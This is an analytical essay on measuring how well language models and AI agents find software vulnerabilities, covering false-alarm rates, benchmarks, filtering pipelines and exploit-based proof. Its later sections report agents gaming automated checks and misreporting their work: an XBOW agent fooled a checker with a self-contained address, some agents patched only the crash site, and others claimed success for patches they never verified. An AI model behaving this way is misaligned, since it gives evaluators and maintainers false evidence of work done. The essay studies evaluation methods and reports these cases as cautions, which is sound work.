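Semgrep recommends using conventional analysis to select suspicious code and then asking a language model about it. That may well be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it. The function came from Anthropic's published account of the flaw, whereas conventional analysis would also have selected functions with nothing wrong in them.

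### A hundred runs on ksmbd

A year earlier, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) reported a similar comparison with far more repetitions. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when an attacker may control its contents. Heelan tested how often OpenAI's o3 model would find the same flaw.

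Heelan wanted a selection of code that an automatic tool could reproduce. ksmbd has a separate handler for each type of request, so Heelan gave o3 one handler, the functions it calls to a call depth of three, and the code that manages connections. This came to about 3,300 lines. The rule is general, but Heelan chose the depth of three because this flaw required it. The prompt also named the type of flaw and urged o3 to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

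In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. These counts add up to 102, so either there is a small error or a few runs were counted in two categories. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. About 22% of o3's alarms were right. But every run used flawed code, so the 28 false alarms don't give a false positive rate for safe code.

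Heelan then supplied all the handlers at once, about 12,000 lines, and o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. The drop from 8 is probably not chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.035). At 8% per run, 28 runs give a 90% chance of at least one hit, while at 1% it takes 230. Each of those 230 runs also has nearly four times as much input, so the total input is about 30 times greater. Checking the handlers one by one would therefore take less input unless there were more than about 30 of them, provided o3 did equally well on each. But at the false-alarm rate in Heelan's first test, 28 runs per handler would also produce about eight false alarms for each one.

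The runs on the larger input also produced a report more valuable than the one hit. It described a use-after-free in the logoff code that Heelan had not known about and that became CVE-2025-37899. An automatic grader that checked only for the original flaw would have marked this report as a false alarm. Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50, so finding it meant reading many useless ones.

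The new report also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw was incomplete, because a second connection could still use the memory just after it was freed. If Heelan had used that fix to make a patched version of the code, the test would have penalised o3 for correctly flagging that version as vulnerable.

### Eleven tools on whole projects

Both experiments concerned one or two flaws in preselected files. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* compared eleven tools on complete projects and large modules. Two were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Five were specialised detectors that combine a language model with a fixed procedure, and four were traditional analysers that apply hand-written rules. The agents' prompts named the class of weakness to look for.

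The first part of the study used 265 known flaws, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The second used current versions of 24 projects and modules, where nobody knew what the tools should find. The table shows the agents' results, summed across classes of weakness.

| Agent and language | Known flaws found | Precision on known flaws | Warnings on live projects | False discovery rate on live projects |
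|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, C/C++ | 66 of 110 (60%) | 40% | 22 (2.4 per project) | 9% |
| Claude Code, C/C++ | 65 of 110 (59%) | 27% | 54 (6.0 per project) | 74% |
| Codex, Java | 99 of 155 (64%) | 52% | 22 (1.5 per project) | 32% |
| Claude Code, Java | 127 of 155 (82%) | 33% | 77 (5.1 per project) | 82% |

Taken together, the two agents had a recall of 60% and a precision of 32% on the known C and C++ flaws. Of the specialised detectors for C and C++, RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found two of the 110 flaws and KNighter found none. CodeQL, a traditional analyser, found 15. INFERROI, the best specialised detector for Java, found 66% of the resource leaks, fewer than either agent did.

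Tools often missed flaws because they didn't recognise a project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. In one Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, one path through the code never releases memory reserved by `nlmsg_new`. Both agents missed this leak because they didn't recognise that the function reserves memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The list is a hint, but a project's developers could write it once and reuse it in every future scan.

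#### Why the two precision figures disagree

Codex's warnings about C and C++ code were right 40% of the time in the first part of the study and 91% in the second. Claude Code's figure barely changed, from 27% to 26%. These comparisons call for caution, partly because the two parts counted errors differently. In the part with known flaws, a warning counted as false if it concerned a file known to be vulnerable but didn't match the recorded flaw. A warning about a real but unrecorded flaw in that file was therefore counted as an error, while false warnings in other files weren't counted.

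On the live projects, the researchers checked whether each warning described a real flaw, but they left most of that work to Codex, one of the tools under test. Unrecorded flaws might explain why Codex's precision was so much higher there, but then Claude Code's precision should have risen too, unless its extra false alarms in other files cancelled the gain. Another possible explanation is that Codex labelled its own reports generously.

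The specialised detectors had false discovery rates of 79% to 100% on the live projects, nearly all of them above 80%. Traditional analysers were little better, at 77% to 100%. The general agents differed mainly in reporting far fewer warnings. IRIS, a specialised detector, produced 232 warnings per Java project with GPT-4, about 98% of them false. With GPT-5.4 it produced 22, of which 79% were false. The better model helped IRIS considerably but didn't help RepoAudit or KNighter.

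#### What caused the false alarms

The researchers classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms, again mostly with Codex. In 63% of them, the tool misinterpreted a particular piece of code, for example by treating a harmless function as dangerous. Another 15% occurred because the tool didn't follow the program far enough across functions, and 9% because it missed a safeguard such as a check or a later release of memory.

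The 63% share for misunderstood code depends partly on how the researchers counted. They assigned each false alarm a single cause and checked for misunderstood code first, so an alarm with several causes usually went into that category. IRIS with GPT-4 also contributed 44% of the cases in the category. Among Claude Code's 103 false alarms, misunderstood code accounted for 42%, missing context for 19%, overlooked safeguards for 18% and impossible paths through the program for 15%.

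One of Claude Code's false alarms shows that access to the whole codebase doesn't guarantee an agent will use it. Claude Code reported that the Linux function `create_cache` could fail without releasing memory it had reserved. Claude Code didn't account for the calling function, which releases the memory when this happens. In another case, a tool analysing the text editor vim combined two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, although no working copy of vim contains both.

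For each warning, Codex made 32 tool calls, such as searching for a name or opening a file, while Claude Code made 21. The researchers suggest that this extra checking explains Codex's lower false discovery rate. That is plausible, but the agents ran on different models, so the number of calls may not be the reason.

#### What so few warnings can show

Codex's false discovery rate of 9% for C and C++ comes from 2 wrong reports out of 22, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 29%. The interval for its Java rate of 32% runs from 14% to 55%, so the study doesn't show that Codex is less reliable on Java. Claude Code's intervals are narrower, at 60% to 85% for C and C++ and 71% to 90% for Java. If the labels are right, the gap between the agents is too large to be chance. But changing a single label would move Codex's C and C++ rate by nearly five percentage points.

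Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat each warning as independent, but both of Codex's errors on C and C++ came from the same module, the Linux kernel's memory management. Each tool also ran only once per project, so the results don't show how much its warnings vary between runs.

A tool may also have a low false discovery rate because it reports very little. Codex reported nothing on vim and several other projects, which could mean that those projects had no flaws of the relevant class or that Codex missed them all. Nobody can measure recall on a live project, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

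The recall of two tools that search the same code can still be compared, because the unknown total number of flaws is the same for both. On the C and C++ projects, Codex made 20 correct reports and Claude Code made 14. If each report concerned a separate flaw, Codex's recall was about 1.4 times as high, whether the projects contained 50 flaws or 500. On the Java projects, Codex made 15 correct reports and Claude Code made 14. Neither agent has a clear lead in recall, because these numbers are small and Claude Code did much better on the known Java flaws.

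### What a codebase-level test must state

Benchmarks that supply a whole codebase still differ so much that their scores can't be compared directly. The table adds two recent ones, *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Hint | What counts as a hit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | None, or the weakness class | An attack that works before the fix and fails after it | Not scored |
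| VLoc Bench | The weakness class | Naming the files that the fix changed | Scored before and after the fix |
| VulnGym | Title and description of the flaw | Two correct locations, each within five lines | Not scored in the main task |
| CWE-bench | What the system does and whom it must withstand | A repair that stops the attack and keeps the program working | Not scored |

On the hardest VulnGym cases, the best agent located 7 of 31 flaws after reading a description of each. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 67% of the flaws at the first attempt without being told what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places needed fixing. Opus 5.5 is much stronger than the models in VulnGym, but the rules also differ. An agent in VulnGym must identify both where an attacker's input enters the program and where it does damage, whereas CWE-bench accepts any working repair. Researchers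 also planted the flaws in CWE-bench, which may make them easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

An evaluator should state which version of the code the AI could search and, if possible, how much of it the AI read, since the AI may read only a small part. One module in the project-scale study, the Linux network drivers, has 3.9 million lines. Heelan's test used roughly eight tokens, the units in which models process text, per line. At that rate, reading the module once would take about 32 million tokens. Codex never used more than 6 million tokens of input on any project, so it can have read at most a fifth of the module. The lack of findings in the rest is not evidence that the code there is safe.

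The evaluator also has to disclose every hint, including the prompt, the class of weakness and any list of suspicious files or functions. Telling the AI that a flaw exists is also a hint. Every codebase in CWE-bench contains a flaw, so an agent tested on it never has to decide that a codebase has none.

Evaluators need to state their unit of counting because tools can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about gpac, a multimedia program, and 4,827 were about functions that never return a null pointer under the project's conventions. A maintainer who understood this could dismiss all 4,827 together. The unit also changes the score for correct findings. The best agent on VulnGym found 22.6% of the hard advisories but only 15.2% of the separate routes to those flaws.

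The budget should cover time, money, tool calls and attempts. Priyanshu and colleagues allowed 15 commands per codebase, which may partly explain why no model located any correct file in 38.4% of their tasks. In CWE-bench, four attempts raised Opus 5.5's score from 67% to 79%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 74% in four attempts for about $0.16, while a single attempt by Opus cost $1.85. But a task counts as solved if any of the four repairs passes a hidden test, and a maintainer without such a test would have to choose among them.

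Evaluators should publish every candidate a model reports, not only the correct ones. On VLoc Bench, the specialised model Antares-3B had almost the same F1 for locating files as GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, 0.223 against 0.229. But it also named files in 97% of the patched codebases, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5. Evaluators should also count runs that end without an answer separately, because Priyanshu and colleagues treat a model that runs out of commands on a patched codebase as having correctly found nothing. One small model, Granite-4.0-1B, got a perfect score on patched codebases and zero for locating flaws.

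Before the test begins, the evaluator should set the rules for matching a report to a known flaw. These rules should specify whether naming the right file is enough, whether the explanation must be correct, and whether secondary findings count. The evaluator should also put reports that match no known flaw in a separate category, so that an expert can examine them before anyone counts them as false.

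## How filtering and running the code change the error rates

Fort responded to the false alarms on the patched FreeBSD function by arguing that a model is only one part of a pipeline, and later stages can discard its mistakes. Many of the error rates above describe a model's first verdict, but a maintainer sees only the reports that pass the later stages. How much these stages help depends on what share of false alarms they remove and what share of real vulnerabilities they also remove.

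### Two checks in a row

The detector in the 50,000-function program flagged 45 vulnerable functions and 2,498 safe ones. Suppose a second model rechecks every alarm, confirming 90% of the real vulnerabilities and wrongly confirming 10% of the safe functions. The pipeline reports a function only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

combined sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

combined false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

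After filtering, about 40 true alarms and 250 false ones remain. The positive predictive value rises from 1.8% to 14%, but the filter discards four or five real vulnerabilities. Another stage with the same rates would leave about 36 true alarms and 25 false ones. Most alarms would then be true, but the pipeline would miss more than a quarter of the program's 50 vulnerabilities.

This calculation needs the second model's error rates on functions that the first model flagged. Its error rates on functions in general are a valid substitute only if the two models make mistakes independently, which is unlikely. A safe function that the first model wrongly flagged probably looks vulnerable, so the second model may well make the same mistake. If the second model wrongly confirms 60% of these functions instead of 10%, about 1,500 false alarms remain and the predictive value is only 2.6%.

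Dependence between the two models' results can also help. The vulnerabilities that the first model finds are probably the easier ones, so the second model may confirm a larger share of them than it would of all vulnerabilities.

### Repeating the search

A pipeline can also run one detector several times and report every function that at least one run flags. If the runs are independent, a detector that flags a function with probability p flags it at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This raises both the sensitivity and the false positive rate. The table compares several rules in the example program.

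| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 5% | 45 | 2,498 | 1.8% |
| Any of three independent runs | 99.9% | 14.3% | 50 | 7,124 | 0.7% |
| All of three independent runs | 72.9% | 0.01% | 36 | 6 | 85% |
| One run, then an independent filter | 81% | 0.5% | 40 | 250 | 14% |
| One run, then a filter that is fooled by similar code | 81% | 3% | 40 | 1,499 | 2.6% |

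Requiring three unanimous runs appears to work best, but that row depends most on the assumption that errors are independent across runs. Three of AISLE's models flagged the patched FreeBSD function in every run. If a detector is wrong about the same 5% of safe functions each time, requiring unanimity removes none of its false alarms, and reporting anything that one run flags adds none. Real models' errors fall somewhere between independent and identical across runs, so an evaluator has to measure the whole pipeline instead of multiplying published rates.

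Running a detector repeatedly helps most when it often misses vulnerabilities. Suppose one run catches 30% of vulnerabilities and flags 1% of safe functions. Ten independent runs would find about 49 of the 50 vulnerabilities instead of 15, but false alarms would rise from about 500 to 4,800. MultiVer, which raised an alarm if either of two agents did, also had the problem of added false alarms, and it had no later stage to remove them.

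### AISLE's open scanner

AISLE tested its argument with nano-analyzer, an open-source scanner that Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For each file, a model first writes a security briefing covering, for example, where outside input enters and which buffers have a fixed size. In a second request, a model uses the briefing to look for vulnerabilities. The candidates then go through several rounds of sceptical triage, in which the model can search the repository for text, before an arbiter model makes the final decision. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

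Fort ran six models on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, three times on the unpatched version and three times on the patched one. AISLE had earlier tested three of these models on the function alone. The table shows those three models' correct verdicts in both tests.

| Model | Function alone, vulnerable | Function alone, patched | Scanner on the file, vulnerable | Scanner on the file, patched |
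|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

In total, there were fewer false alarms and more misses, as the arithmetic predicts. The likelihood ratio rose from about 2.3 to 6. But the samples are too small to establish that either error rate changed (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.29 for the patched code and 0.21 for the vulnerable code), and all of the improvement on patched code came from GPT-OSS-20b.

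The two tests differed in more than the filter. In the second, the models received a whole file instead of one function, which could explain the extra misses, and the prompts contained worked examples. The triage stage could also look up definitions elsewhere in the repository. That may have helped with the patched version, because the usual false alarm was that a length could be negative, and the declaration that rules this out is in another file. Fort's table gives only final verdicts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the triage removed.

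The scoring also covered only one bug. A run on the patched file counted as correct if it reported nothing related to CVE-2026-4747, even if it raised false alarms about other parts of the file. The 8 of 9 therefore shows how often the pipeline avoided reporting one fixed bug, and can't be used as its specificity on whole files.

The scanner seems to be much less sensitive to other flaws. Fort also tried it on vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL. The models reliably detected only a handful, and some were missed by every model. The published table includes only one OpenSSL flaw, the one the models detected most reliably.

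#### Scanning the whole kernel

Fort then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel directory, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. The scan took ten hours. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

Hundreds of findings remained after triage. AISLE sorted them by the scanner's confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing confirmed one in the same subsystem as CVE-2026-4747. Another was a memory error about 26 years old. AISLE could trigger it in a test, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating it when Fort wrote.

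This is much better evidence for AISLE's thesis than the isolated function was, because nobody pointed the scanner at the vulnerable code. Cheap models in a simple pipeline can find new bugs in a mature kernel. But Fort does not state how many of the 30 to 40 reports were real, and AISLE did not report reviewing the hundreds of others, so the scan's predictive value is unknown. Thirty to 40 reports is a manageable number for a whole kernel, as Fort says, but the filter left hundreds, and AISLE's reviewers chose where to stop reading.

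### An independent rerun

*System Over Model, Tested*, a blog post by clearbluejar, gives a fuller count. Clearbluejar, who is outside AISLE and teaches a course on such pipelines, ran nano-analyzer on the subsystem that contains the FreeBSD flaw (about 50 files and 20,000 lines), using two models that run on a single consumer graphics card.

With Gemma 4 31B, the scan produced 157 candidates, and 30 survived triage. The blogger read all 30 and found one real defect, a deadlock in which the program waits forever for a lock it already holds. Triage removed 81% of the false alarms if all the discarded candidates were wrong, but only 3% of the surviving reports were right.

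Thirty survivors in 50 files would correspond to 21,000 in the whole kernel, far more than the hundreds AISLE got. The two scans used different models, and models probably flag code that handles network messages more often than most kernel code. A team can't predict its own workload from someone else's scan.

CVE-2026-4747 was not among the 30. Gemma's description of the function included a nonexistent check that limited the copy to 96 bytes, so the flaw never became a candidate. GPT-OSS-20b's 173 candidates did include the flaw, but the scanner dropped it after three triage rounds returned "uncertain", "valid" and "uncertain".

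Both misses were partly due to chance. When the blogger repeated Gemma's scan of that file, Gemma found the overflow in 17 of 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed triage in 11 of 14 further attempts. A single run is evidently a poor measure of a pipeline's sensitivity. But the repeats covered only the file with the known flaw. A team that didn't know where the flaw was would have to repeat the scan on all 50 files, and each repeat could add false alarms from the other 49.

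#### Asking whether an attacker can get there

The blogger then added a stage in which the same model tries to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker's input enters the program. The model looks up the function's callers, checks whether the attacker controls the relevant length, and rejects findings in code that never runs or that another check protects. This reduced Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four. Gemma's original 30 didn't include CVE-2026-4747, so the blogger fed a report of it to the filter separately, and the filter kept it in all five runs.

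clearbluejar describes the survivors as code that an attacker can reach but that has adequate limits, so they still need checking by hand. If that applies to all five, the filter also discarded the deadlock, the only real defect on the list. That may have been correct for a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, if no attacker could trigger the deadlock.

With the target included, a reviewer would have six reports to read instead of 31, and one of the six would be the real vulnerability. The filter uses the same model as the earlier stages, but it probably works because it gathers evidence they lacked. However, the evidence that it keeps real vulnerabilities comes from a single flaw, and the blogger designed the filter after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove, so it needs to be tested on other code.

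#### Finding more places to look

A pipeline can also improve on its model in ways other than filtering. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compared three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on web applications whose real vulnerabilities Semgrep's researchers had identified.

| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
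| Claude Security, Anthropic's own pipeline | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

Semgrep's pipeline uses conventional program analysis to list the places where requests enter an application, then sends them to the model one at a time. It found 3.5 times as many vulnerabilities as the prompt alone, at nearly the same precision. This supports Fort's view that the system matters, though Semgrep built both the test and the winning product. A more elaborate system isn't always better, since Claude Security cost about a hundred times as much per real finding and found no more.

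### Proof by running the program

All the filters so far are models that read code. Dolan-Gavitt reported in 2025 that asking a model whether its own finding was real still gave very high rates of false alarms. XBOW instead required the AI to supply evidence that ordinary software could check.

The usual evidence of a memory error is a crash. A sanitizer is a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation. If `save_name` receives 100 bytes, the sanitizer stops the program as soon as `memcpy` tries to write past the end of the buffer and reports where this happened. Without the sanitizer, the program might overwrite a few neighbouring bytes and continue without crashing.

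Such a test can have a very low false positive rate. Suppose that, of the example detector's 2,543 alarms, it confirms 80% of the true ones and one in 1,000 of the false ones. That leaves 36 true alarms and two or three false ones, a predictive value of about 94%. No filter in the earlier examples came close to this without the assumption that repeated runs were independent.

#### Planted flags

Many attacks on websites don't crash anything. For these, Dolan-Gavitt describes planting a flag, a long random string, somewhere outsiders shouldn't be able to read, such as a file on the server or a table in its database. An agent that returns the string must have got access somehow, because it couldn't have guessed it.

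Other tests work without access to the server. If an agent reports a way to insert commands into a database, it must supply one request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The checker then sends both and times the replies itself.

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real flaws. For example, an agent might claim that a flaw exposes any file on a server. A lenient test might only require a request that returns the standard list of user accounts. A stricter test could require a script that fetches any file the checker specifies, but this would reject some real flaws for which the agent couldn't write a reliable script.

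#### Working exploits

The most demanding evidence is an attack that succeeds. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a pipeline that looked for flaws in the Linux kernel through which an ordinary user could gain full control of a machine. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in the results. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the count at each stage:

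| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in an isolated test system | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents attacked virtual machines running a standard Linux distribution with its protections switched on. An exploit that gives an ordinary user administrator access on such a machine is very strong evidence of a vulnerability.

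The counts of flaws that dropped out are harder to interpret. The pipeline failed to reproduce 584 (25%) of the possible flaws, but some of these may have been real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger. A better attacker might be able to use some of the reproduced flaws that lack a working exploit. The counts also don't measure how many vulnerabilities the search missed. GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 flaws in a similar run in July. The October run found more than five times as many, even after developers had spent three months fixing the kernel, so the earlier model must have missed most of what was there.

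### CyberGym's automatic control

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a patched-code control to this kind of proof. The benchmark contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In the main task, an agent gets the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark then runs the input on both the unpatched and patched code with a sanitizer, and the input must crash only the unpatched code.

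The second condition excludes inputs that crash the program for some unrelated reason. It serves the same purpose as the patched twin in AISLE's rerun, but a machine checks the input instead of a reader checking the model's explanation, so a model gets no credit for a plausible but wrong account of the flaw.

The best systems solved about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in June 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. In August the security company TrendAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It put its own system about 13 points above Mythos 5, at roughly 97%. About 30% of that system's proofs used no language model, so the score reflects the whole pipeline more than any model in it.

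depthfirst, which is also a security vendor, considers the main task saturated. Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark itself, for example when the description doesn't match the patch. A difference between 90% and 95% may then mean little.

An agent can also score well while raising many false alarms. Every task contains a vulnerability, and the agent can keep submitting inputs until one works. Failed inputs don't lower its score.

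#### Taking away the description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the vulnerability description. Agents got a whole codebase, typically more than 600,000 lines, and had to find a flaw, trigger a crash and write a patch, with limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of the 920 tasks. In 65.9% of tasks, its patch also stopped that crash and passed the project's own tests. Only 22.2% of tasks ended with a patch that also stopped the crash from the flaw recorded in the benchmark.

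Most of the successes therefore seem to have involved some other flaw, and Shi and colleagues count these as valid. GPT-5.4 succeeds in two thirds of the tasks if any vulnerability counts, but in less than a quarter if it must find a particular one. The first figure is relevant to an attacker, who can use any flaw, and the second is closer to what a defender means by sensitivity.

The control is also weaker here because the agent itself writes the patch that has to stop its input from causing a crash. A few agents added a check only where the crash occurred, without fixing the underlying mistake. Such a patch passes the test, but another input might still trigger the flaw.

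#### When the fixed version crashes too

In the original CyberGym experiments, the agents' inputs crashed the fixed version 759 times. Under the benchmark's rule these were failures, but not all were false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran the inputs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes, which came from nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. In 18 other cases the official patch had been incomplete, as Heelan's first fix for ksmbd was. An automatic control can show that an input doesn't isolate the repaired flaw, but a person still has to find out what the input triggered.

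The same is true when there is no fixed version to compare with. Wang and colleagues also had two models search the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and seven vulnerabilities, four of which GPT-5 had also found. A capture-recapture estimate based on this overlap gives a total of about 39 vulnerabilities (22 × 7 ÷ 4), so even GPT-5 would have found little more than half. The true total is probably higher, because two such similar models tend to find the same vulnerabilities.

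### What execution misses and how it misleads

Sanitizers detect only certain kinds of problems. Shi and colleagues list logic errors, injection flaws, concurrency bugs and web security problems among the mistakes that don't trigger sanitizers. For example, a website can show one customer another customer's invoice without causing any error that a sanitizer would detect. Dolan-Gavitt says flaws in access rules and business logic are hard to validate automatically, although people can plant flags by hand in places such as other users' private profiles.

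Even among memory errors, some flaws are much easier to prove than others. Triggering a flaw in an image library, for example, may require an input with a valid header, several correctly formed sections and one malformed field. In CyberGym's first experiments, two agents succeeded in only about 10% of the tasks where the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, and these tasks made up two thirds of the benchmark. Newer systems do far better, but a pipeline that requires a crash as proof will still tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to reach. Because its sensitivity depends on the kind of flaw, a single sensitivity figure can mislead.

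A crash can also be genuine without proving a vulnerability. Suppose an agent tests `save_name` with a small program of its own:

```c
int main(void) {
    char input[100] = {0};
    save_name(input, sizeof(input));
}
```

The sanitizer will correctly report an overflow. But if the real program calls `save_name` only through `handle_request`, which checks the length first, no attacker can cause this crash. The evaluator can avoid this problem by requiring that the input enter the program where an attacker's input would.

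Agents can also satisfy a test without doing what its designer intended. One of XBOW's agents seemed to have stolen a server's password file, but a quoting mistake had made it read the file on its own machine. In another case, the checker opened a web address in a browser and treated a message box as proof that an attacker could run code on the site. It didn't check the type of address, so the agent passed by supplying one that contained the code itself, without finding a flaw in the site. Random flags are harder to fake, but an agent can retrieve one without finding a flaw, because some home storage servers let their users read any file by design.

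For similar reasons, Shi and colleagues prevented agents from editing the test files. They also found agents that claimed success for patches they had never checked. The evaluator has to run the proof, and in an environment the agent can't change.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Attackers may seem to have no reason to care about false alarms. They don't have to convince a maintainer, and they need only one flaw that works. If they can run a copy of the software, a machine can try every candidate and discard those that fail. For them, the useful figure is the cost per confirmed flaw:

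cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of the search + number of alarms × cost of checking one) ÷ number of flaws confirmed

False alarms still add to this cost. Suppose searching the 50,000-function program costs $500 and produces the usual 2,543 alarms. An automatic test costs $2 per alarm and confirms 36 of the 45 real flaws. A human reviewer takes 20 minutes per alarm at $100 an hour and recognises all 45. In the second row of the table, a better detector has cut the false alarms from 2,498 to 250. These prices are invented.

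| False alarms | Cost per flaw, automatic test | Cost per flaw, human review |
|---|---|---|
| 2,498 | $155 | $1,895 |
| 250 | $30 | $230 |

Better specificity lowers the cost per flaw by a similar proportion for human reviewers and the attacker, but it saves the reviewers about $1,665 per flaw and the attacker only $125. An attacker who expects to gain thousands of dollars from a flaw can afford to use the worse detector. Low specificity on snippets is therefore weak evidence that software is safe from attackers who can copy it and test it cheaply.

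In OpenAI's Linux run, such a pipeline cost an average of $1,279 per exploitable flaw, according to Radar Digital, including discovery, validation, the exploits and the proposed patches. The July run had cost about $3,100 per flaw. These averages include the money spent on candidates that yielded no exploitable flaw, which the price of a single successful run omits.

The argument has limits, however. Attackers can't plant flags in a company's private web service, and each failed attempt on a live system may give them away. For targets like these, and for flaws that no machine can check, false alarms also waste attackers' time and may expose them.

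Defenders can use the same automatic tests, often more easily because they control the software. But they can't treat every unproven candidate as harmless, since it may be a real flaw that the AI failed to trigger. They also have to understand and repair what they find. OpenAI says that in its *Patch the Planet* programme, judging agents remove duplicates and likely false positives, then security engineers confirm the strongest findings by hand. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that people also checked the Linux findings before OpenAI reported them to the maintainers.

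Just testing 948 correct reports would take one person six to eight weeks at Leano's rate of 15 to 20 minutes per report. Developers had merged fixes for 61 of the flaws by the end of OpenAI's ten days of scanning and analysis. XBOW had a similar backlog in 2025, with 174 vulnerabilities reported and about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports.

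Most published prices leave out the cost of human review. Semgrep's $0.62 per true positive, for instance, covers only the AI. At 69.4% precision, a team reads 1.44 reports for each real vulnerability, which takes 22 to 29 minutes at Leano's rate. At $100 an hour, that adds $36 to $48, around 60 to 80 times the price of the AI. depthfirst recommends that evaluations report false positives per confirmed issue, which would let defenders estimate the cost of review themselves.

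## Who decides that a reported vulnerability is real

Any count of true and false alarms depends on a reference standard, the method used to decide whether a report describes a real vulnerability. Semgrep's researchers read every finding, CyberGym runs an agent's input on two versions of a program, and OpenAI's Linux pipeline attacks a virtual machine. Anthropic relies mainly on outside security firms, and curl on its own maintainers. These methods can give opposite results for the same finding, which is how one batch of reports to curl could be 11% correct when judged as vulnerabilities and 91% correct when judged as bugs.

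### One finding, several verdicts

The table shows how five standards would probably treat some invented findings.

| Finding | Crash under a sanitizer | Working attack | Outside firm | Maintainer | CVE of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in `save_name` that any sender can trigger | Yes | Probably | Real | Vulnerability | Yes |
| The same overflow when the only caller checks the length | Yes, in a small test program | No | Real bug | Bug | No |
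| A later report of an overflow that is already known | Yes | Probably | Real | Duplicate | No |
| A web application that shows one user another's invoice | No | Yes | Real | Vulnerability | Yes |
| A library function that crashes if a programmer ignores its documentation | Yes | No | Depends on the firm | Not a bug | No |

Whether a duplicate report counts as a true positive depends on what is being measured. It counts in a test of the AI's judgement, because the AI recognised a real flaw. But it does not add to the number of vulnerabilities a search has uncovered, and a maintainer still has to read it.

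In May, curl's maintainers judged findings similar to the one in the last row. Stenberg explains that three of the five vulnerabilities in the Mythos report were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, so the maintainers called them false positives. Another project might have accepted them and changed the code. In the report, "confirmed" meant only that the AI had rechecked each candidate against the source code.

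In November, curl received 45 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They included inputs or programs that reproduced the problems, but the maintainers accepted few of the reports as vulnerabilities. Following the advice in one report would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg says 80% of the verdicts were "just a bug", compared with about 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in the year. He concludes that the reports were good but too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities.

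Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires much less proof. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) divides the 271 bugs the model found for Firefox 150 into 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla generally doesn't build an attack to see whether a bug is exploitable. It rates a bug as high if a sanitizer reports a typical symptom, such as a write outside a buffer, and assumes someone could exploit it with enough effort. This avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake and leaves more time for repairs.

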